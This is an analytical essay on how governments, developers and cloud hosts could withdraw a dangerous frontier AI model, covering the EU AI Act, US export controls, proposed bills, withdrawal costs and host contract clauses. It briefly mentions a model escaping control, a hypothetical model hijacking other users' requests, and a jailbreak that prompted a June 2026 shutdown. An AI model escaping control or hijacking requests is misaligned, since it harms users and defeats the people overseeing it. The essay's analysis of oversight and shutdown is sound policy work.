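The EU's AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission delegates this work to its AI Office, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider, roughly the company that puts a model on the market, to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act defines "withdraw" and "recall" only for AI systems, where a withdrawal stops further supply and a recall disables a system that customers already have. Cutting off a model's existing customers is probably closer to a recall.

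The article sets a surprisingly low bar for requesting withdrawal. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat that condition, so the only stated test is that the request is "necessary and appropriate". But EU courts expect measures to be proportionate, and a provider could reasonably argue that withdrawal, as the harsher step, needs at least as much evidence.

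The Commission would probably start by asking for documents. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, it must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. If the documents aren't enough, or the Act's panel of independent scientists issues an alert, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model and requires the provider to give it access. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure.

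The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety. Those rules normally allow a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, but in an urgent case the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. The Commission could therefore act within days if it already had good evidence, but would probably need months if it didn't.

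The Commission's demand under Article 93 is formally a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that took in $40 billion the previous year could be fined up to $1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

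The Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, mainly delayed rules for high-risk AI systems. The consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Article 93. The power is four months old, so nobody knows how readily the Commission will use it.

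The Commission's power to order a model withdrawn also covers only the EU market. If it ordered Claude withdrawn, Amazon could still serve American customers from the same weights.

### Who counts as the provider

The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. Anthropic is the provider of Claude on Bedrock because it trained the model and is the legal seller there. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give a similar example, in which a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository and remains the provider.

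Microsoft is a harder case because it sells OpenAI's models from its own machines and holds its own licence. Those facts alone probably don't make it the provider. OpenAI developed the models, and Microsoft sells them under OpenAI's model names. Microsoft bought a share in a company with its own plans and did not commission a product, which weakens the argument that its large investment means it "had them developed".

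Under the guidelines, a host or other company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so neither Microsoft nor a bank that fine-tunes GPT-4o on its own letters would normally qualify as a provider.

If the Commission told OpenAI to withdraw a model, OpenAI would have to get Microsoft to remove it from Foundry. The Act also places duties on distributors, but it defines them as companies that supply AI *systems*, so a host that sells access to a model alone doesn't clearly qualify. OpenAI could be fined for failing to withdraw a model that it lacked the technical power to remove.

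The Commission's guidelines may offer a way round this. If a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. If OpenAI withdrew a model from Europe and Microsoft kept it in Copilot, for example, the Commission could try to treat Microsoft as the provider and send it a separate request. But the Commission wrote the rule with a different situation in mind, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

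### The Code of Practice

The Commission also has a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, developers may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take suitable measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code.

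This is firmer than most of the companies' own frameworks because it expressly covers models already on the market. But each company still judges whether the risk is acceptable, and a signatory can leave the Code and try to show compliance another way. Amazon and Microsoft signed for the models of which they are the providers, so their signatures add little for Claude on Bedrock or GPT-6 Astra on Foundry.

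### Export controls in the United States

Commerce used a very different power, export controls, when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The fullest legal analysis is the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The directive was an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The Commerce Department can send such a letter without a hearing or a public finding, and it takes effect at once. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

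Commerce cited two legal bases. The first was a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and didn't identify any military-intelligence use. The second was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits better but still requires an export.

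The main legal doubt is whether answering a prompt exports anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it, and someone who chats with Fable never sees its weights or code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

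Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work back, laboriously, from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model a deemed export.

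The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it helped someone build a controlled item. But the letter restricted whole models and named no such items.

I think the critics have the stronger argument, at least for people who only send prompts. But a company under such an order can't easily wait to find out whether they're right. Wilful violations of export rules carry up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a company would have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not simply that the decision was unreasonable.

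The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable's outputs are informational materials, which a related sanctions law protects. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made a court ruling much less urgent.

### Whether an export order could bind a host

Commerce addressed the June letter to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether any provider was still routing requests to the models "through managed services or secondary platforms", so its lawyers evidently didn't assume that the letter had ended all access.

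Commerce could probably have reached Amazon too, since it can send an "is informed" letter to any company. If serving a model to a foreigner is an export, Amazon is the exporter on Bedrock, because Amazon's servers produce the answer. The export rules also forbid anyone from dealing in an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A host that knew about the order and kept serving the model would take a serious risk even without receiving its own letter.

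Commerce has a stronger legal case for stopping a host from copying a model's weights to a data centre in Tokyo than for stopping a Japanese customer from using a copy in Virginia. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that access to the weights is probably a release of technology, and sending them abroad looks much more like a traditional export than answering a question does.

But an export order works poorly against a danger that users of any nationality could pose. If a model helped amateurs make a virus, Commerce could restrict foreigners' access, but American amateurs could still use it. The June order ended American access only because Anthropic couldn't check nationality in time. A company that could check nationality by the next order could comply and keep selling to Americans.

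### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an AI safety accord on 29 September 2026. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google is the only signatory among the three big cloud hosts, which also include Amazon and Microsoft.

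*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

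None of these steps creates a power to stop a model. An auditor might find a danger that a company had missed, but the published commitments don't require anyone to withdraw the model as a result. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. However, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them at the accord's launch.

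The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June. It had not published the framework by 9 September, when advocacy groups argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a process giving the government priority access to frontier models should not be confidential.

### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the government the power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee.

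The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model if any of these presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

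The secretary could quickly issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. It could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. A provisional order would expire within 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on new evidence.

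The bill deals with hosts better than either existing law. An order would also bind anyone who knows about it and "acts in concert or participation with" the developer in the suspended activity. Amazon serves Claude under an agreement with Anthropic, so it would very likely be bound. By default, an order would also extend to fine-tuned versions of the model, including the copies that Microsoft's customers keep after the original is no longer available.

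If OpenAI obeyed a withdrawal order, Microsoft might still keep serving the model under its own licence and could argue that it was no longer acting in concert with anyone. American courts use almost the same phrase for injunctions, and they have long held that an injunction doesn't bind an outsider who acts independently.

But the secretary could probably close this gap by naming Microsoft in the order. The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would let the secretary suspend such a company's deployment of "a frontier model", which need not be one the company trained. Google surely meets that definition through Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft would too if they have trained a model that large. The sponsors may not have intended this reading, but they could easily add hosts to the bill expressly.

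Anyone bound by an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation for each day it continued, and up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company also wanted fines tied to global revenue. Anthropic then circulated a more cautious draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October.

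Under that draft, Commerce could not issue an order itself. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Commerce would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk, with much the same thresholds for deaths and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. No other agency or official could suspend a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who check the model. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

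Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that Anthropic's draft bill doesn't require the judge to weigh the harm of *not* blocking a model. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one on catastrophic-risk grounds. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Cimino also said that the draft doesn't include everything Anthropic wants to become law.

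A similar disagreement has reportedly held up a Senate bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, citing Punchbowl, reports that Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

| | AI Act, Article 93 | June 2026 export directive | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Existing law, doubtful use | Proposal | Proposal |
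| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Finding | "Necessary and appropriate" | No public finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who must obey | The provider | The company that gets the letter | The developer and those acting in concert with it | Not reported for hosts |
| Speed | Normally at least ten working days, faster if urgent | Immediate | Immediate if urgent | As fast as the court |
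| Maximum civil penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Twice the transaction's value, or a set sum if higher | $10 million per violation per day | Not reported |
| Review | EU courts | Very limited | Hearing, then a court after a final order | A court decides first |

### The case for a public order

If a government order covered hosts, the developer would not have to persuade each one separately, and Microsoft's licence would matter much less. The order would also take the decision away from managers whose company loses money by stopping.

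I think a strict contract with each host could also make a stop credible to some extent, so the claim that *only* a public order can do so goes too far. But two companies that both lose money from a withdrawal can agree to soften their contract or choose not to enforce it, which they can't do with a law. Anthropic was similarly free to drop its own pause promise.

A government is unlikely to order a model withdrawn unless it believes the model is dangerous. If only the developer believes this, a reluctant host may have no order to obey. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed evaluators who check the largest developers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, so a private finding could lead to a public order. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk during a structured dialogue,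 and the Commission can make them binding. This is closer to Schelling's idea of gaining trust by limiting one's own choices. A developer could offer to withdraw its model if a test went badly, though the commitment would bind only the developer.

### Mistaken and unfair orders

The June directive is the best evidence of both the power and the dangers of a public order. It removed two models from every cloud, but it was issued over a jailbreak that gave little help beyond what weaker models already offered. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of AI regulation quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, warned that arbitrary and unexplained orders "will make companies slow-walk new models". Companies might also become less willing to tell officials about a weakness if they could lose the whole product by doing so.

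Anthropic had little warning that it needed permission. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* points out that the executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, so on paper Anthropic should have felt free to release Fable. The directive came ten days after the order. The Cato Institute objected that a few officials were making such decisions with few effective constraints, and urged Congress to pass a proper framework.

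Some people also suspect the government was punishing a company it disliked, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk a few months earlier. The evidence is mixed. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described one set of officials phasing out Anthropic's models in May while another worked to expand agencies' access to Mythos, which doesn't look like a united campaign. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 soon afterwards, but they made that request before the model's release, whereas Anthropic was threatened with prosecution three days after releasing its model.

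Anthropic's draft bill makes more sense against this background. Hashim calls it the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". A judge who had to approve the June order in advance would at least have asked what the threat was. But requiring approval would delay an order, and the government would have to prove that harm is imminent when the best evidence may be a laboratory test that nobody has had time to repeat.

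The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a model withdrawn before the order is reviewed, which seems better for a danger that could kill people within days. But its safeguards are weaker than they look. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and a provisional order could last 45 days. Under the Act, the government could have kept Fable 5 offline for all 18 days of the June shutdown without defending the decision before a judge. Anthropic would have been entitled to a hearing, but the commerce secretary could have chosen the hearing officer.

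The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June letter, since Commerce could cite concern about foreign access instead. A government that favours a company, or depends on its model, could also decline to issue an order, and the bill wouldn't let the developer, the evaluators or the public force the secretary to act.

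## What a withdrawal would cost developers and hosts

A developer that withdraws a model because of its own finding chooses to lose the revenue, whereas one under a government order has no choice. The best public evidence of how large that loss might be is the share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 and amended a week later. A month without its best model would probably cost Anthropic somewhere between one and a few billion dollars, which it could afford. A permanent loss of customers or a fall in the share price could cost much more.

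### Anthropic's income and its bills

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

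*Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage. Much of its revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*).

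Anthropic's own contracts are much less flexible. It has agreed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with some payments as late as 2045. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September, slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Some contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes a minimum payment even for capacity it doesn't use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that about $213.8 billion of the total comes with a right to terminate or with conditions that must be met first, so Anthropic might avoid paying some of it.

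Much of this money will go to the companies that host Claude. In its October prospectus, Anthropic put its commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). A week later, it raised Google's part from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. Anthropic has warned that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on other agreements and threaten its access to essential resources (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

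News coverage of the prospectus has concentrated on these totals and doesn't establish how much of Anthropic's revenue comes through Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry, or what rights the hosts would have if Anthropic asked them to remove a model. Franzen reports that Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of the year. If that includes the hosts' commissions, it gives a rough ceiling on what they earn from selling Claude, at less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

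Anthropic told investors that safety decisions can cost it money. It estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months, which is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms, and it warned that tighter enforcement may affect revenue. It also discussed problems with the data retention rule for Fable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that rule among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter.

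In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. That would satisfy one condition of the policy's remaining promise to delay, though the promise also depends on how far ahead or how careful its competitors are. Anthropic may soon have to decide what a delay is worth to it.

### The revenue lost in a month

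A simple formula gives a first estimate:

lost revenue = annual revenue × the model's share of revenue × (days ÷ 365) × the fraction of use that does not move to the developer's other models

Suppose Anthropic's annual revenue is $47 billion, close to its pace in the second quarter. If the model brings in 50 percent of that and stays offline for 30 days, and 40 percent of its use doesn't move to another Claude model, Anthropic loses about $0.77 billion in revenue.

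The third-quarter revenue in the amended prospectus is equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. With the other three inputs unchanged, the loss rises to $1.11 billion. Those three inputs are assumptions, so they are worth varying.

| Assumed case | Model's share of revenue | Days offline | Use that does not move | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stop, good replacement | 20% | 7 | 20% | $0.05 billion |
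| As long as the June shutdown | 50% | 18 | 40% | $0.67 billion |
| Basic case | 50% | 30 | 40% | $1.11 billion |
| Customers dislike the replacement | 50% | 30 | 80% | $2.23 billion |
| Three months | 50% | 90 | 40% | $3.34 billion |
| Every Claude model | 100% | 30 | 100% | $5.57 billion |

The last case matters because switching to an older model helps only if that model doesn't have the same problem. If Anthropic found a jailbreak that got dangerous biological advice out of all its models, customers would have no Claude model to switch to.

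These sums will also go out of date quickly. The market research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic was earning at a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October, which would raise the basic case to $1.3 billion.

The formula's assumption that usage brings in just as much money after moving to another Claude model is too optimistic. Sacra lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that a customer sends and $50 per million that the model writes. Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. If 60 percent of usage moved from Fable to Opus and the amount of text stayed the same, Anthropic would recover only 24 percent of the lost model's revenue. The basic loss would then be $2.12 billion, nearly twice the first estimate.

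The estimate also leaves out losses after the model returns. A bank that spends the month testing OpenAI's models may keep using them. Losing customers worth 5 percent of its revenue for a year would cost Anthropic another $3.4 billion, and losing one average customer from its top five would be enough to cause that.

### The computing bills that continue

During a 30-day withdrawal, Anthropic would owe about $5.7 billion under its existing commitments if the next year's payments were spread evenly. Anthropic would owe this money anyway, so it is not an additional cost on top of the lost revenue. A withdrawal would save very little, because Anthropic would still be paying for most of the chips that had been running the model.

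Anthropic could use those chips to serve its other models or do research, or it could let some of its short-term deals for capacity lapse. It has at times wanted more computing power than the clouds would supply, and the capacity it bought at short notice in the third quarter was expensive. While computing power is this scarce, Anthropic might recover a decent part of the cost of a withdrawal. It would recover less if demand for Claude fell generally, because it would then have long contracts for capacity that it couldn't use.

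### Whether Anthropic would accept the loss

Anthropic's leaders would probably worry less about the direct loss than about meeting the company's computing commitments and protecting its share price. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for those commitments, so it can't easily treat a drop in sales as a one-off expense. Its shares have also traded publicly since November. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the range that Dina reports from before the listing, a 3 percent fall in the share price would cost shareholders $45 billion, about 40 times the revenue lost in the basic case. The founders and employees who have to make the decision would bear some of that loss.

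Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look at whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and reads it as ruling out a unilateral slowdown at the frontier. That reading fits the company's removal of its pause promise in February. Still, a prospectus exists to sell shares, so its tone is fairly weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if its own researchers found something frightening.

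Withdrawing the model for one month, or even three, would not push Anthropic into default. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The basic loss is less than 1 percent of the September figure.

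The June shutdown is some evidence too. It fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when Anthropic more than doubled its revenue and made its operating profit. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so very little of that revenue depended on it, and customers could blame the government. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for six months would be a much harder test.

Liability could make selling the model more expensive than withdrawing it. Anthropic warned in its S-1 risk factors that an AI catastrophe might do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Suppose a withdrawal would cost $2.1 billion, and an attack using the model would cost Anthropic $100 billion in damages and lost business. Withdrawing the model would save money on average if it reduced the probability of such an attack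 by more than 2.1 percentage points. An executive who believed the safety team's warning might well think the risk was higher than that.

The threat of liability is a weaker incentive to withdraw a model when the potential harm is greatest, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If an engineered virus did $10 trillion of harm, a company worth $1.5 trillion would pay for at most 15 percent of it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Victims would also have to prove, perhaps years later, that the model had made the attack possible, whereas the revenue lost by withdrawing the model would show up in the next quarterly results.

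A withdrawal could help or hurt Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company, and a prompt withdrawal might persuade customers that it is sincere. But businesses also want a supplier whose product will remain available. Franzen advises them to consider service continuity and how easily they can move work between providers. Customers who have prepared for an interruption would suffer less from a withdrawal, but they could also leave Anthropic more easily.

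On these figures, Anthropic could fairly easily afford to withdraw a model for a few weeks if it had an acceptable older one to offer. It would be much less likely to withdraw its best model indefinitely while OpenAI and Google kept selling theirs, because the lost customers and the effect on its share price would soon matter more than a month of lost sales.

### What the hosts would lose

If a developer withdrew a model, the big clouds' income from renting computing power to the developer would be fairly safe, since take-or-pay terms oblige the developer to keep paying. The clouds would lose their cut of the model's sales, but might recover some of it from whatever customers used instead.

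A host that sells rival models can lose less from a withdrawal than the developer does. If a customer moved $1 million of spending on Bedrock from Fable to GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic would lose the sale, while Amazon would still be paid for serving a model. If the customer chose one of Amazon's own Nova models, Amazon wouldn't have to share the revenue with an outside developer. Google is in a similar position, because Claude competes with Google's Gemini models on Google Cloud.

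A host that sells its own competing models should be easier to persuade when a developer asks it to take a model down. That competition could also make the host too quick to believe the worst about a competitor's model and too slow to act on a problem with its own. A developer might also hesitate to tell a host about a danger if the host's sales staff could use the news to promote a rival product.

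The hosts also compete with each other. If Amazon removed Fable a week before Google did, some of Amazon's customers might move their work to Google Cloud and stay there. Each host would find a withdrawal easier to accept if it knew the others were stopping on the same day.

Amazon's shares in Anthropic give it a reason to be more cautious. Fortune (2026) estimates from public filings that Amazon owns a mid-to-high-teens percentage of the company. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its investment in the first quarter of 2026. If it owns 16 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 3 percent fall in the share price would reduce the value of its stake by $7.2 billion. In the basic case, Anthropic's sales of the model across all services total only $2.8 billion a month, so Amazon's cut of the Bedrock sales would be small by comparison.

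Google also owns part of Anthropic, but these stakes give the hosts little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that normally has no votes. To the extent that Amazon and Google hold these shares, they can't use them to vote out directors who withdraw a profitable model. They have more influence as suppliers, because Anthropic needs their data centres to train its next model and would think carefully before starting a dispute with either company over the current one.

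Microsoft's position with OpenAI is similar in some ways. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Withdrawing a model would not obviously reduce that commitment, so Microsoft could still expect to be paid even if OpenAI had fewer products to run on Azure.

OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a total cap. If the share were 20 percent, a withdrawal that cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales would reduce its payments to Microsoft by $200 million. But if OpenAI still reached the cap eventually, Microsoft would receive the same total, only later. A temporary withdrawal should therefore concern Microsoft a little less than it would if Microsoft took a share of OpenAI's revenue forever.

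Microsoft has more to lose through its stake in OpenAI. If the stake fell 3 percent from its 2025 valuation of $135 billion, Microsoft would lose about $4 billion on paper. It would also have to replace the model in its own products, such as Copilot. Amazon and Google don't have to do this when they stop selling Claude to outside customers. Microsoft can now offer customers Claude as an alternative, so it has less reason to resist a withdrawal than when OpenAI was its only source of frontier models.

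### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could make the company's directors more willing to accept these losses. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the board, so ordinary shareholders can't replace most of the directors for withdrawing a profitable model. Anthropic intends the trustees to be experts in fields such as AI safety and national security who have no financial interest in the company.

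Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This gives directors a good legal defense if a shareholder complains that they should have put profit first. It is less help to someone who thinks they should have withdrawn a model, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue over the balance, and courts give directors wide discretion.

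*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that firing a chief executive, revoking a licence or resigning in protest would not change the decision on whether to pause, except where a board is accountable for something other than the share price. Anthropic comes closer to that than most listed companies, but its trust's main power is over who sits on the board. If the trustees disagreed with a decision to keep selling a model, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. That could take weeks, and a serious jailbreak may need a response the same day.

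The seven founders own a company that holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

The trust could do more before an emergency than during one. It could choose directors who would insist on deciding in advance which test results require a withdrawal, how much revenue the company is prepared to lose, and who can act if the chief executive disagrees. The directors might, for example, let the safety officer take a model offline for 72 hours without anyone else's approval. On the assumptions in the basic case, three days offline would cost Anthropic about $110 million, or roughly 0.7 percent of a quarter's revenue.

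## Proposals to keep the stop in the developer's hands

Even if Anthropic's directors let a safety officer take a model offline for 72 hours, the officer would still have to ask Amazon to stop serving it on Bedrock. Two kinds of proposal would make that request harder to refuse. A developer could sign a contract that requires the host to stop serving the model when asked, or it could encrypt the weights so that the host's servers cannot load them without the developer's key.

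### An early plan for withdrawing models

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy set out an early plan for dealing with a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. They wanted developers to have milder options than a full shutdown, such as blocking some users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a feature or forbidding a risky use. With these options, a developer that considers a shutdown too drastic is less likely to do nothing.

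They recommended that when a partner holds a model's weights, the developer should require the partner to comply with the developer's decisions to restrict or withdraw the model. They didn't draft the contract term for this or say which ordinary contract terms might interfere with it.

The proposals for customers are more specific. A "deployment correction clause" would protect the developer when it restricts a model, and any service guarantee would exempt emergencies, so that the developer isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. Customers in areas such as energy or emergency services would need a fallback, possibly an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer would work out the cost of refunds before release.

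In one imagined case, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. By five, the security team has concluded that there has been a hack, but the chief executive is asleep. The team's leader consults the plan, shuts the model down without further permission and alerts the company that supplies the computing power.

O'Brien and colleagues also worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more customers came to depend on them. Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses relied on either.

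Later proposals mostly involve practising for emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular joint rehearsals by AI companies, suppliers of computing power and government agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that existing incident plans don't fit frontier AI and calls for tested instructions for each kind of company involved. O'Brien and colleagues made much the same requests in 2023, which suggests slow progress.

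*Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented ways to limit, suspend, retire or shut down models and found that four vendors only partly offered them. It gave AWS and OpenAI credit mainly for their ordinary retirement procedures.

The same paper says Google has consent and revocation procedures that cover Claude Mythos and Fable. These come from Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which amends a customer's agreement with Google and doesn't determine Google's obligations to Anthropic.

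### A clause that a host might sign

Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, renegotiates its contract with its host, Northgate. A reasonably strong clause might have these terms:

- **Trigger:** Larkspur can suspend a model by sending Northgate a signed statement that it has found a serious danger. Northgate must comply first and can dispute the finding afterwards.
- **Deadline:** Northgate blocks every request within two hours, including requests to customers' fine-tuned versions.
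- **Copies:** Northgate locks the weights immediately. If Larkspur makes the withdrawal permanent, Northgate deletes them within 14 days and a senior manager certifies that it has done so.
- **Rehearsals:** Twice a year, the companies remove a little-used model and record how long it takes.
- **Losses:** Larkspur pays for customers' unused capacity, up to an agreed limit.
- **Review:** An independent expert decides within 30 days whether Larkspur had reasonable grounds. If it did not, it also compensates Northgate.

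The duty to comply first is the most important part. Without it, Northgate could spend a week questioning the evidence while customers kept using the model. But the duty gives Larkspur a power it could abuse, for example by suspending a model on Northgate to push customers towards its own service. Compensation discourages this, though if the sum were too large, Larkspur might hesitate to suspend a model that posed a real danger.

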